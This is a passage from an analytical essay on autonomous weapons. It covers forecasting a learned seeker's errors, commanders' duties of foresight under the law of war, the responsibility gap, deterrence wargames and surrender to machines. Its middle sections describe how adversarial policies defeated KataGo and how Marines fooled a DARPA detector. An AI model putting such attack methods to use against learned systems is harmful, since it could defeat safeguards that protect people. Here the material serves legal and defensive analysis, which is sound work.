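Of these experiments, only the Vicki study compared practice and explanation directly, and practice was clearly better. In the other studies, explanations helped people describe an agent or calculate a simple formula's output, but not forecast the agent's moves consistently or catch the formula's worst mistakes.

However, most of these explanations showed how the software had reached an answer. An instructor could instead tell operators where it fails. Chandrasekaran and colleagues did not test whether a sentence such as "it usually answers no to 'Is it raining?', whatever the photograph shows" would have taught workers as much as 50 examples did. The closest evidence comes from the note about unusual apartments, which helped people correct the formula's errors when they could see the formula. This gives some support to specific warnings that a tester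 could write, such as one about covered tractors.

Bansal and colleagues found in related experiments that workers learned Marvin's errors more easily when the rule behind them had few conditions and no random element. Practice would therefore do little to help people predict a learned system's errors when those errors have no visible pattern.

### From the laboratory to combat

None of these experiments involved soldiers forecasting what a weapon would do, and studies of people supervising drones and other remote vehicles have tended not to measure forecasting. In *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021), online workers and seven people with drone experience watched videos of missions and answered questions about what the drones were doing. *Natural Language Interaction to Facilitate Mental Models of Remote Robots* (2020) describes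 an assistant that explained the actions of autonomous vehicles used offshore. Operators rated their own understanding slightly higher after the explanations, but those ratings do not show whether they could forecast the vehicles' actions any better.

Soldiers might predict better or worse than the volunteers in these experiments. They train for months and know what vehicles look like under camouflage, whereas Bansal and colleagues designed their game so that nobody could have expertise. But soldiers' experience of what is hard to recognise could make them more likely to rely on the "hard implies easy" rule. Soldiers also have less time. Players of the strategy game had eight minutes and sometimes ran out, while the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute at most.

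Feedback is probably the largest difference. Vicki was wrong about 42% of the time, so a worker saw about 21 errors in 50 photographs, each within seconds of making a forecast. An operator whose seeker errs in 2% of encounters would need about 1,050 encounters to see as many. In snow, where the error rate is 12%, it would still take 175. These figures assume the operator always learns what the weapon hit, but drone crews may have no way to know. If a report of a wrongly struck vehicle arrives weeks later, the operator may not remember what the screen showed.

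Units could recreate the laboratory's conditions away from the front by having operators practice on the same stopped recordings that a tester could use to score their forecasts, with an instructor showing them immediately what the seeker did. If the recordings were chosen to include many errors, operators could see 21 of them in an afternoon, but they would also need to know the true error rate. The Vicki results give reason to expect this to work for errors with a visible pattern, though it would need a trial with soldiers. Operators would also need new recordings when the enemy changed its camouflage, and more practice after any software update that introduced new errors.

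## What must a commander be able to foresee under the law of war?

The main legal rules on how well a commander must be able to predict a weapon before using it are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 57 places its central duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which means commanders and their planning staff, not designers or testers. The article names no rank, though Switzerland at first accepted these duties only for officers commanding a battalion or more, under a reservation it later withdrew. An operator who chooses where and when to use a weapon also has these duties, but one who only switches it on where and when someone else has ordered might not.

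Another clause requires an attack to stop "if it becomes apparent" that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. The clause doesn't specify who must stop the attack, so it also applies to an operator watching a screen. It has little effect once the weapon is out of contact, because what the sensors detect is no longer apparent to a person. *Algorithmic fog of war* (Kwik and Van Engers, 2021) reports that lawyers generally agree that the law of war binds humans and not their tools.

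The United States and Israel have not joined the treaty, but customary law, the rules that bind states through general practice, still applies to them. At a roundtable published by the International Institute of Humanitarian Law (IIHL, 2021), a speaker from the Israel Defense Forces said, in a personal capacity, that it was widely accepted that custom requires certain precautions. States disagree about the exact scope and wording of these precautions.

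### What each duty requires a commander to forecast

Under the principle of distinction, commanders may attack only combatants and military objectives, and must do "everything feasible" to verify that a target is one or the other. With a guided bomb, they can check the building they plan to hit. When a weapon selects its own targets, they have no specific object to check beforehand, so they have to forecast which types of object it will attack and how often it will mistake civilian objects for military ones.

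The treaty sets no maximum error rate, and Kwik and Van Engers point out that no weapon has ever been perfectly accurate. They mention the M-87 Orkan, a rocket that the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia regarded as indiscriminate because it was too inaccurate to direct at specific targets in Zagreb. The comparison with a learned seeker is imperfect, since a seeker may pick the wrong object and hit it precisely.

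Proportionality prohibits an attack that "may be expected to cause" civilian harm excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". To apply this rule, the commander needs a forecast of the total harm. Suppose a weapon will probably attack three military trucks, injuring or killing an average of 0.2 bystanders per strike, and will also make an average of 0.1 mistaken attacks on civilian cars carrying three people each. The expected harm is 3 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 3, or 0.9 people, and the commander must weigh that against the value of destroying the trucks. Mistaken attacks arguably belong under distinction and not in this sum, but the commander needs the error rate in either case.

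The duty of precaution requires commanders to choose the means and methods of attack that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, so they have to compare the harm they expect from each option. A commander who knows that a seeker fails far more often in snow can take the precaution of waiting a few hours for the snow to stop, but would see no reason to wait if given only the seeker's average error rate.

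None of these duties requires a commander to know what the weapon will do in its next encounter. Rates and expected totals are enough if they fit the conditions of the attack. Queguiner describes the precautionary rules as clear standards of conduct that are worded flexibly because mistakes and misjudgements are inevitable.

### The reasonable commander

Courts consider what a reasonable person in the commander's position would have foreseen with the information available at the time. They do not simply accept what the commander claims to have foreseen, or expect the commander to have foreseen what an expert with the designer's files could have.

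One source of this standard is the trial of Lothar Rendulic, who commanded a German army retreating through northern Norway in late 1944. On Hitler's orders, his troops burned homes across the region and forced out the inhabitants. According to the United Nations War Crimes Commission's *Law Reports of Trials of War Criminals* (1949), he argued that military necessity required this, given the situation as it appeared to him at the time. He said he had feared a Soviet advance, which never came. An American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him of the devastation in 1948, refusing to judge him with hindsight. It convicted him on other counts and sentenced him to twenty years in prison, as the Nuremberg Trials Project's *Transcript for NMT 7* (1948) records.

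The facts of the Rendulic case only weakly support the rule. The legal scholar Nobuo Hayashi summarises recent research on the case in *Honest Errors, the Rendulic Rule, and Modern Combat Decision-Making* (Articles of War, 2023). Historians found that Rendulic himself had thought only some of the destruction was necessary. The judges also failed to examine what he knew, or could have found out, at different places and times.

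Hayashi quotes the judges' key sentence in two versions. In one, Rendulic could "honestly" conclude that the destruction was necessary, and in the other he could "reasonably" conclude it. A commander with a learned weapon might honestly believe whatever figure is on the data sheet, even though a reasonable commander would notice that no conditions are stated for it. On Hayashi's account, the law now requires a mistake to be both honest and reasonable, and a commander who errs after failing to check the accuracy of the available information has acted unreasonably.

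*The Rendulic Rule and the Law of Aerial Warfare* (Piątkowski, 2013) applies the rule to decisions based on intelligence that later proves outdated or false. Relying on an error table measured on last year's software would raise the same problem.

The fullest statement of the test comes from the Yugoslav tribunal's trial of Stanislav Galić, who commanded the Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo from 1992 to 1994. Under ICTY's *Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galić* (2003), an attack is disproportionate if a "reasonably well-informed person" in the attacker's position, who made sensible use of the available information, could have expected it to cause excessive civilian casualties.

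The judges applied this to the shelling of a crowd at a football match. Half of the victims were soldiers, but the judges held that anyone planning the attack would clearly have expected excessive harm to civilians. The tribunal's summary, ICTY's *The Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galic* (2003), stresses that the rule concerns expected harm, not actual harm. A commander may therefore have broken the law even if the weapon's seeker happens to find the right truck, or have complied with it even if the weapon kills a farmer.

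### Does "available" include what the manufacturer knows?

Several states made declarations when they joined the treaty, each with its own wording on which information counts. Austria's refers to the information "actually available" to the commander, Germany's to all information available to the person responsible at the relevant time, and the United Kingdom's to information from all sources that is "reasonably available".

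Suppose the manufacturer's logs show that a seeker sometimes attacks covered tractors, but the commander has never heard of this. The commander seems not to be at fault under the Austrian wording, but under the British wording a court could ask whether the commander would have learned of the problem by calling the army's technical staff.

The British wording fits Article 57 better. A duty to do "everything feasible" to verify a target would mean little if commanders could rely only on the information they already had. A sensible reading is that information is available if the commander could have got it, in the time there was, from someone it was reasonable to ask. A staff with three days to plan can ask questions that a Patriot crew with a minute has no time for. The ICRC describes continuing controversy over which precautions are feasible, and lists the urgency of destroying the target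 among the factors. Nasu (2025), in *The Rule of Law in Armed Conflict*, similarly writes that obligations depend on the information and resources available at the time.

On this reading, facts that a manufacturer keeps to itself are not available to the commander. They may still have been available to the state, which could have demanded the logs in the purchase contract. If so, the failure lies with the officials who bought and issued the weapon.

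Knowledge of a weapon's weaknesses can also fail to spread within an army. Kwik and Van Engers use the 2003 Patriot shootdowns as their example of a failure to pass on such knowledge, which they blame on too little attention to finding weaknesses during design. But if Hawley is right about the operational tests, the Army already had the information and failed to pass it on.

Hayashi raises the same issue for drone operators, who can hardly go beyond their authority to look for hidden target data. He suggests in Articles of War that whether an operator's belief is reasonable might depend on how people higher up formed their judgements. This would prevent an army from making every commander's ignorance reasonable by telling its commanders very little. But it would be unfair to convict an individual because of facts that only a test office knew. It would be better to judge the state by everything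 its armed forces knew and the commander by what the commander could have found out.

### From a breach to a war crime

A commander can break the rules on attack without committing a war crime, because a crime also requires a guilty state of mind. The Rome Statute, which set up the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack at civilians, or to launch an attack knowing that it will cause civilian harm *clearly* excessive in relation to the military advantage. For a consequence such as a death, Article 30 generally requires that the accused meant to cause it or knew that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events".

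A commander who knows that a weapon has a 2% chance of attacking a civilian car does not know that it will attack one. But if the commander launches 200 such weapons in a month, the chance of at least one mistaken attack is about 98% (1 − 0.98^200). It's unclear whether a prosecutor could consider the month's launches together, and one wrongly struck car might not count as clearly excessive.

A standard called *dolus eventualis* requires only that the accused knew of a risk and reconciled themselves to it. ICC pre-trial judges accepted this standard in 2007, but others rejected it in 2009, and the court has since required the accused to have known that harm was close to certain. The Case Matrix Network also sees a hint in the wording of one offence, attacking protected buildings, that recklessness may not be enough.

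The Yugoslav tribunal set a lower standard in Galić, holding that a person attacks civilians "wilfully" if they act recklessly, which means accepting that a result may happen without being sure it will. Negligence, where the person never thinks about the result, is not enough. An officer who reads in a report that a seeker sometimes attacks ambulances and then releases it beside a hospital may be reckless, while one who never opened the report is probably only negligent.

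The judgment is not entirely consistent. The ICTY judges also wrote that the prosecution must show the attacker "was aware or should have been aware" of the victims' civilian status. "Should have been aware" sounds like a negligence standard. The tribunal's summary includes only "was aware".

For disproportionate attacks, the ICTY summary says the attacker must have known of the circumstances that created the expectation of excessive casualties. In the football case, the crowd was such a circumstance. For an autonomous weapon, the circumstances could include its error rate and the number of civilian cars on the road. A commander who knew both figures could then hardly argue in their defence that they had never used them to estimate civilian casualties.

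These standards give people a reason not to learn too much. Kwik and Van Engers warn that high opacity could shield users and designers by keeping them ignorant, and they give a financial example. An American court convicted a trader, Coscia, of using an algorithm to place false orders, relying heavily on testimony that he had requested that function. If he had only told a learning program to maximise profit, and it had learned to place false orders on its own, proving intent would have been much harder. Hayashi proposes that the ICC accept a mistake of fact as a defence only if the mistake was reasonable, which would exclude wilful blindness.

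Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander can be guilty of failing to prevent or punish crimes that they should have known their subordinates were committing. It applies only if a subordinate committed a crime. A weapon can't commit a crime, and an operator's innocent mistake isn't one. Jenks and Roff (2022) argue in *AI Enabled Weapons* that the theory of command responsibility will have to change as militaries adopt AI-enabled weapons.

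### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think the problem goes deeper than the wording of criminal statutes. Andreas Matthias gave it a name in *The responsibility gap* (2004), which concerned learning machines in general, and Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). Sparrow imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have clearly surrendered, and asked whom anyone could justly blame. Put together, the argument runs roughly like this:

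1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can foresee and control its behaviour.
2. A learning machine's behaviour comes partly from its training and experience, so neither its maker nor its user can foresee or control what it will do.
3. The machine can't be responsible either. Sparrow's reason is that nobody can meaningfully punish it.
4. So nobody is responsible for some of the harm it does.
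5. It is wrong to wage war by means that leave nobody responsible for the deaths they cause.
6. So it is wrong to use such weapons.

Matthias stopped before the last two steps and concluded that society must either give up such machines or face the gap. Kwik and Van Engers list Sparrow among writers who considered making the machine accountable, but Sparrow raised the idea in order to reject it.

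Most of the problems are in premise 2, which doesn't distinguish between what different people can foresee. Matthias's best cases are machines that keep learning in use. The maker tested an earlier version of such a machine, and the user may have no tests at all. But if a seeker's software stays fixed after training, the designer may know that it fails in snow while the commander does not. In that case communication has failed, and it makes sense to look for the person who should have passed on the warning.

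The premise also does not specify what people must foresee. Someone with the error table can predict how often the seeker will fail in snow, though not when, and that knowledge is often sufficient for blame. Being unable to foresee who will step on a landmine does not excuse a soldier who lays one in a school playground.

Sparrow anticipated a similar comparison, to long-range artillery that sometimes goes astray. He replied that the more a machine chooses for itself, the less fair it is to blame the officer who sent it. His reply is persuasive when the officer has no idea what kinds of choices the machine might make, but much less so when the officer has read how often it makes a particular mistake and sends it anyway.

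Other replies do not dispute premise 2. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed in 2015 that a senior officer could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the weapon does. Someone would then answer for any death, but the officer might be a volunteer scapegoat who did nothing wrong. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), attack premise 5 and argue that the most important question is whether a weapon distributes risk fairly, not whether someone is to blame. One could also make users or makers pay for harm without proof of fault, but Kwik and Van Engers cite several writers who oppose such strict liability in a military context for legal, philosophical and economic reasons.

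These replies still leave a gap. If the enemy invents a new kind of netting, and the seeker responds in a way that no careful designer, tester or commander could have predicted, perhaps nobody is to blame for the first death. Ordinary weapons cause blameless accidents too. A second death is different because someone should have reported the first by then.

### Relying on planners, weapons specialists and lawyers

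A failure that several people could each partly foresee is more worrying than one nobody could foresee. Merel Ekelhof, who studied how militaries choose and strike targets, argues in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019) that the debate focuses too much on the person who releases the weapon. In a planned air strike, intelligence staff study the target, and weapons specialists choose the bomb and estimate the damage, partly from collateral damage tables. Lawyers advise and a commander approves. A pilot who drops a satellite-guided bomb through cloud may never see the target and relies on this earlier work.

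Reliance of this kind is normal and can be lawful. It works for a conventional bomb because each specialist's contribution concerns the same aim point. With a learned seeker, the weapons specialist may know how often it attacks a civilian vehicle, while an intelligence officer knows how many such vehicles are on the route. Even when a mistaken attack is likely, neither figure may look alarming alone, so someone must be assigned to combine them. Ekelhof's account is a good reason to judge the whole process and not only the last person in it, but it also makes it easier for everyone to assume that someone else has combined the figures.

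No rule expressly prohibits opaque AI, but Kwik and Van Engers conclude that using *fully* opaque systems could be unlawful because it would hinder so many of a commander's duties that depend on foresight. They say a commander needs a reasonable understanding of how the weapon will work in the situation at hand, including how other vehicles, civilians and enemy countermeasures may affect it, but they don't expect commanders to audit an algorithm while lives are at stake. Citing another author, they suggest that knowing how the system's inputs relate to its behaviour would probably be enough.

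If so, their conclusion applies to fewer weapons than it seems to. The volunteers who learned to predict Vicki did so from examples, and the explanations they saw made no measurable difference. A commander with good data on the weapon's error rates in the day's conditions could likewise make every forecast that Article 57 requires, even if no one could explain the network. It would be unlawful to use a weapon whose behaviour the commander cannot forecast, whether or not an engineer can explain it.

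William Boothby, a retired Royal Air Force lawyer, warns in the Lieber Institute's June 2026 post on unexplained AI outputs that a system may have reached the right answers in tests for the wrong reasons, and may later apply the same logic with disastrous results. A seeker that recognised tanks by the dusty track they stood on would pass every trial at that test range. An explanation of its outputs could expose the flaw before the weapon is used in war. Explanations therefore matter much more to whoever decides whether test results will hold elsewhere, usually a designer or tester, than to the commander who receives the results.

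Boothby also wants testers to work from a complete list of the factors that can make a system perform badly. Kwik and Van Engers quote computer scientists who think no such list is possible for complex tasks. The scientists seem right, so a commander will always rely on partial assurance.

In Boothby's view, commanders are entitled to assume that the weapons their state issues comply with the law, within the limits set by the legal review and instructions for use. This is fair to commanders, who can't repeat years of testing. But the assumption covers only the weapon, because whoever wrote the instructions could not know which road the commander would choose or who would be driving on it.

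### "98% correct"

Suppose a commander expects ten enemy armoured vehicles and 490 civilian vehicles to use a road this evening. The commander has a loitering weapon with one warhead, which will attack the first vehicle it classifies as armoured. The planning card gives its performance as "98% correct", without stating any conditions. The commander has three hours before launch but asks no questions in that time, and then launches the weapon.

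The 98% figure could mean at least three things. If 98% of the weapon's attacks in trials struck armoured vehicles, and the trial traffic resembled this road's, the chance of hitting a civilian vehicle is 2%. If the weapon correctly classifies 98% of armoured vehicles and 98% of civilian ones, it would mistake about 9.8 of the 490 civilian vehicles for armoured ones and recognise about 9.8 of the ten armoured vehicles. Its one attack, on the first vehicle it classifies as armoured, would then have about a one in two chance of hitting civilians. If the figure means only that the weapon recognises 98% of armoured vehicles, the commander can't tell from it how often the weapon would mistake civilian vehicles for armoured ones.

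Launching was probably unlawful, even if the weapon destroyed a tank. The commander had three hours and a staff to ask, and their answer could have changed the decision, so the commander did not take all feasible precautions. No court has decided such a case, and a defence lawyer would argue that few officers would have seen the ambiguity. That argument will weaken as armies teach officers to look for such ambiguity.

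The commander would have a better defence if the weapon's instructions expressly allowed its use on busy roads at dusk. Most of the blame would then move to the officials who approved those instructions. The commander would also have a better defence if the enemy column had appeared four minutes away, leaving no time to ask anyone. Even then, the planning staff had the card for months and could have asked what it meant.

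The ICC would be unlikely to convict the commander in any of these versions, because the commander did not know that the weapon would hit civilians. Under the Yugoslav tribunal's approach, the commander would face a greater risk of conviction if they noticed that the figure might mean an even chance of hitting civilians and launched anyway.

The commander should first have asked what the 98% was a percentage of, and then how many civilian vehicles the weapon had passed in trials and how many of those it had attacked. The commander should also have asked how many trials there were, what the light, weather and cover were like, and whether the software had changed since. The weapons specialist may not know the answers. The commander could then work out the worst case, which here is an attack on one civilian vehicle, possibly a full bus. That might not be excessive if the column were about to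 shell a town. But a weapon that is as likely to strike a bus as a tank is still hard to describe as directed at a military objective.

The commander could also have used a weapon whose target a person selects, or waited for the traffic to thin. With only ten civilian vehicles on the road, a weapon that classified 98% of both civilian and armoured vehicles correctly would mistake an average of 0.2 civilian vehicles for armoured ones, and the chance of its one attack hitting civilians would fall from about 50% to 2%.

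## What should adversaries and civilians be able to predict?

How much enemy soldiers and civilians should be able to predict about an autonomous weapon depends on which behaviour they are trying to forecast. Both groups have to forecast what the weapon will do, and a wrong forecast may kill them. Unlike a commander, who can ask the staff or the manufacturer what a figure on a planning card means, they can't ask anyone. The weapon's owner has good reason to keep some of their forecasts poor, because an enemy who knows which camouflage a seeker misses will use it. But enemy soldiers who can't tell how to surrender to a weapon have little reason to stop fighting, and civilians who don't know where it is searching can't stay away.

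### Opponents who look for failures

An average error rate holds only if nobody is choosing the encounters to make the weapon fail. The seeker in the snow example has an average error rate of 2% only because snow is fairly rare. An enemy who put out decoys only when it snowed would raise the rate to 12% without changing the weapon.

An opponent can also search for failures that the owner has never seen. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) did this to KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. They trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat it. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position, as anyone with a copy could, but had no access to the weights.

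Training the first adversary took only 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversary won 99.9% of its games against a version of KataGo that chose moves without looking ahead. The researchers then wrote a rule that blocked its trick, and the adversary lost all of the next 1,000 games. But they trained a new adversary against the patched program, using about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it found a different weakness. This one won more than 97% of games against KataGo at a setting much stronger than the best human players. Even when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer, the new adversary won 72% of 50 games.

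The adversary was bad enough at Go that human amateurs could beat it. It beat KataGo by leading it into blunders that a person would avoid. For most of a lost game, KataGo typically put its chance of winning above 99%, so its estimate was no use as a warning. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without a computer's help. Players had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before.

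KataGo's developers responded by adding positions from the attack to its training. The old adversary then won none of 50 games against one of the retrained versions, but after further training of its own it won 47% of 400 games against the same network with more search. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

| Defence | Result against a newly trained adversary |
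|---|---|
| More training on positions from known attacks | The adversary won 91% of games with a new kind of trick |
| Nine alternating rounds of attack and defence | The adversary won 81% of games |
| A different type of network | The adversary won 78% of games |

The first two adversaries each used about 6% or less of the computing power spent on the program they beat. These are the attackers' better results, though. The adversary that won 81% of games won only 4% when the defended program searched further ahead, and Tseng and colleagues found it easy to defend against any single fixed attack. An owner who learns which trick the enemy is using can probably stop it, but there may be others.

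An enemy would usually have a harder job attacking a weapon than the Go adversary had attacking KataGo. That adversary could play as many games as it needed against a perfect copy, and losing did it no harm. An enemy that captures a drone may be able to copy its network and test it on pictures, but can't drive a tank past a live weapon thousands of times. Attacks are also weaker without a copy. The adversary trained on KataGo won only 6.1% and 3.5% of games against two other Go programs, although people who had learned the strategy did better. These results support keeping a weapon's software out of enemy hands. They also suggest that designers looking for blind spots should attack the weapon this way before an enemy does.

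People can find failures without any of these methods. Hauptman (2023), in *Marines Outwitted an AI Security Camera by Hiding in a Cardboard Box*, retells an episode from Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds*. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had built a system to detect people. According to Futurism's *Marines evaded military robot hiding inside cardboard box*, eight Marines spent six days helping to train it. They then tried to reach and touch it undetected, mostly by not looking or moving like people on foot. Inquirer's *DARPA Robot Fooled By Marines Hiding In Boxes* reports that the system detected none of them.

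The Marines had an advantage that a real enemy might lack, because they had watched the system learn and could guess what its training hadn't covered. The story describes a single trial of an unfinished detector, not a weapon. A DARPA spokesperson told Business Insider that detection in the next experiment exceeded expectations in a far more challenging environment. Still, the Marines needed only a day to find behaviour that the system couldn't handle, and a human guard would have noticed a moving cardboard box.

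### Choosing at random from a known policy

One response is to make the weapon's behaviour unpredictable on purpose. A simple game shows that this can be compatible with the commander's duty to foresee what the weapon will do, although the two seem to conflict.

Suppose a drone can guard one of two gates each night. An attacker who reaches the first gate unopposed gains 3, and one who reaches the second gains 1. An attacker who meets the drone gains nothing.

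| | Drone guards first gate | Drone guards second gate |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on first gate | 0 | 3 |
| Attack on second gate | 1 | 0 |

Suppose a drone can guard only one of two gates each night, and an attacker gains 3 at the first gate if it is unguarded, 1 at the second if it is unguarded, and nothing at a guarded gate. If the drone always guards the first gate, the attacker goes to the second and gains 1 every night. If the drone instead guards the first gate with probability *p* and the second gate otherwise, an attack on the first gate gains 3 × (1 − *p*) on average, and an attack on the second gains *p*. When *p* is 3/4, both attacks average 0.75, so even an attacker who knows the odds exactly can't do better than that. With any other odds, the attacker could average more than 0.75 by choosing the better gate, so 0.75 is the game's "minimax value".

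Wang and colleagues use the same idea to define a player's exploitability as the amount by which the best possible reply beats the minimax value. Always guarding the first gate is exploitable by 0.25. Randomizing at the wrong odds can be worse. If the guard tosses a fair coin, the attacker can go to the first gate every night and gain 1.5 on average, which is 0.75 above the minimax value.

Even if the drone guards each gate with the right odds, an attacker can exploit a pattern in its choices. Suppose it rains one night in four, and the drone guards the second gate when it rains and the first gate when it doesn't. A tester who only counted nights would find nothing wrong, because the drone still guards the first gate three nights in four. But an attacker who spotted the pattern would gain 3 on wet nights and 1 on dry ones, an average of 1.5. A learned policy could easily contain a pattern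 like this without anyone intending it.

The owner can therefore share the policy with everyone on its own side and keep only tonight's choice secret. A commander who knows the odds can plan patrols and work out expected losses. A tester can simulate a thousand nights to check the odds and look for patterns in the choices. The operator may see tonight's choice when the drone takes off, or may not need to.

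Deliberately making a weapon's behavior random doesn't excuse the commander from foreseeing harm. If the software might send a drone to a gate beside a market, the commander has to judge the danger to shoppers before allowing that option. The software can choose at random among positions that the commander could lawfully have ordered, but nobody could lawfully let it decide at random whether to attack an ambulance.

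Some nights will also go worse than the average. An attacker who always tries the first gate gets through one night in four. If the owner couldn't survive losing that gate even once, then 3 was too low a value for it. A higher value would keep the drone there more often.

The owners of the Go program KataGo didn't know about its weakness, but an opponent who did could predict the blunder and win almost every time. This is the reverse of a good random policy, which the owner understands and the opponent can't predict. If a weapon makes errors that nobody at the company can explain, the enemy may be the first to learn when they happen, so that unpredictability doesn't make the weapon safer.

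### When a rival can't forecast the response

Before a war, each side tries to deter the other by making it expect a severe response, so each needs to predict the other's behaviour to some degree. A state that sends a ship towards a disputed island to show resolve has to guess how the other side's autonomous weapons will respond to the ship. If it guesses wrong, it may start a fight that neither government wanted. It may also mistake a malfunction for an ordered attack and return fire.

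The best-known attempt to study this is a wargame that Yuna Wong and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, describe in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). Wong explains in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that in the scenario China was the dominant power in its region, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it, and all of them had AI and autonomous systems. The designers wanted to know whether a conflict could escalate at machine speed if machines made decisions that fast.

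In the wargame, the speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation that players hadn't intended. Wong says that the machines escalated in ways humans "didn't expect and couldn't manage". The game's designers had speculated that robots might destroy each other without anyone caring much, but people later died in the simulated conflict, and the first deaths changed the course of the game. Players also changed how much autonomy they gave their systems in order to show resolve. A rival can read that signal only if it can tell which setting a machine is on and what the setting means. Wong and colleagues expect machines to be worse than people at understanding such signals, especially signals that one side wants to de-escalate.

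This single exploratory game shows how unintended escalation could happen, but not how likely it is or whether human crews would have avoided it. According to an article in War on the Rocks, a stronger test needs parallel "control" and "treatment" games that differ in the factor under study.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran such a comparison in 2023. In its study *Algorithmic Stability*, 29 players with at least ten years of national security experience advised a fictional nuclear state in a crisis with a nuclear rival. The organisers randomly split them into two groups with identical briefings, except that one group received an intelligence estimate of how far the rival had adopted AI and the other learned that this was unknown. In the first round, each player chose three responses from a menu of 24, ranging from diplomacy to military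 moves.

The two groups' choices showed no statistically significant difference. Players who didn't know the rival's AI capabilities did put more weight on diplomacy in discussion, and thought both sides would be safer if they understood each other's systems. CSIS also concluded that gaps in intelligence about a rival's algorithms make escalation more likely, but only once fighting has begun.

With 29 players, the game could have missed a small or moderate effect. The rival's moves also followed a script that escalated regardless of what the players did, so the game measured what experts chose but couldn't show whether their choices would have led to war. It also concerned AI throughout a government, including intelligence analysis, rather than weapons that fire by themselves. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) comes closer to studying such weapons. It put 107 national security experts into a fictional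 crisis between the United States and China, in which a new weapon set to fire automatically misfires and causes Chinese casualties. But it mainly compares human players with language models, so it doesn't isolate the effect of being unable to predict the weapon.

There is a serious argument that uncertainty strengthens deterrence. Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the Indo-Pacific, has threatened to turn the Taiwan Strait into an "unmanned hellscape" with "a number of classified capabilities", according to the Atlantic Council's *Aquatic Tiger* (2026). An invasion planner who doesn't know what those capabilities are can't prepare a defence against them, and may have to assume the worst. Thomas Schelling, an economist who helped found deterrence theory, argued long before AI that a threat can work even if its maker leaves part of the outcome to chance.

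A short calculation shows where this argument holds. Suppose a rival would gain *G* by crossing a line and lose *L* if the weapon attacked. The rival thinks the chance of an attack is *p* if it crosses and *r* if it stays out. It does better to stay out when

(*p* − *r*) × *L* > *G*

Suppose the rival gains 4 by crossing the line and loses 10 if the weapon attacks it. If the rival thinks the weapon would attack half of all intruders and nobody else, crossing adds 5 to its expected loss, so it stays out. The argument for uncertainty is correct in this case, because a 50% chance of a response is enough to deter the rival. But if the rival also thinks there is a 20% chance that the weapon will attack ships that respect the line, crossing adds only 3 to its expected loss. That is less than the gain, so the rival crosses.

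Paparo's threat is vague about the means, which does little to weaken deterrence. Vagueness about what triggers the weapon is more dangerous, because a rival that can't tell safe conduct from provocation has less reason to restrain itself. A state can keep a drone's range and sensors secret and still announce which waters it defends.

Rivals could agree on some of this in advance. CNAS (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security, recommends rules for uncrewed systems that build on existing safety rules for ships and aircraft, though it notes that successful confidence-building measures have been rare. Such rules would let a rival predict how a drone will behave when the two sides meet at sea without revealing how to hide from it.

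Machines may also matter less than this discussion suggests. A separate RAND study for the US Air Force found that individual technologies typically enable deterrence to fail but are not the main cause. It attributed the greatest risk to several technologies together aggravating the older causes of failure.

### How to surrender to a machine

Once fighting has started, enemy soldiers should be able to predict that they won't be attacked if they surrender. The law of war forbids attacks on anyone who clearly expresses an intention to surrender and then neither fights nor tries to escape. Sparrow (2015), in *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, asks whether it is ethical to use autonomous weapons that can't reliably recognise surrender.

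Sparrow accepts that some weapons will be good at recognising tanks. Recognising surrender is harder, because the weapon has to recognise what people are doing and what they mean by it, and the signals vary between countries and types of unit. Sparrow says that someone who surrenders intends to stop fighting, to have the enemy see this, and to make it so plain that failing to see it would be unreasonable. Soldiers can do this with a human opponent because both sides know roughly what a white flag means. To do it with a learned system, they would need to know which signals it will recognise, and they can only guess. Raised hands may work, or the network may classify them as someone lifting a rifle.

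One way to let adversaries know how to surrender to an autonomous weapon is an electronic beacon with an internationally agreed signal. Sparrow thinks such beacons are plausible for ships, aircraft and armoured vehicles, much less plausible for every infantry soldier, and wildly implausible for militias. The weapon would still have to recognise ordinary signals of surrender, unless states agreed that anyone without an active beacon remained a legitimate target. Under that agreement, soldiers who had lost their beacons would have no way to surrender.

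Another way is to restrict the weapon to targets whose surrender is easy to recognise. To surrender, tank crews typically turn the turret backwards, open the hatches and stand on or beside the vehicle. Submarines can surface and fly a white flag. Sparrow's best example is the CAPTOR, an American sea mine containing a torpedo, which was designed to attack only submerged submarines. A submarine that surfaced to surrender was no longer a target, so the mine didn't need to recognise surrender. Telling an enemy about this rule would give them little advantage, because a submarine on the surface has lost its main protection.

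Soldiers could abuse a published surrender signal by making it whenever the weapon appears and resuming the fight when it leaves. Feigned surrender is perfidy, which the law of war forbids, but a weapon that can't send or save a recording leaves no evidence of it. A drone also can't take prisoners, and Sparrow thinks soldiers who surrendered to one with no human unit nearby could rightly rejoin the fight after a reasonable time. Their enemies might then suspect every surrender to a machine. An army that publishes a signal should therefore also be able to send people to collect those who use it, or at least keep watching them.

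Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019) points out that the law also protects people left defenceless by wounds or unconsciousness. An unconscious soldier can't signal or act on an announcement, so the weapon, or whoever sends it, has to deal with that case without the soldier's cooperation.

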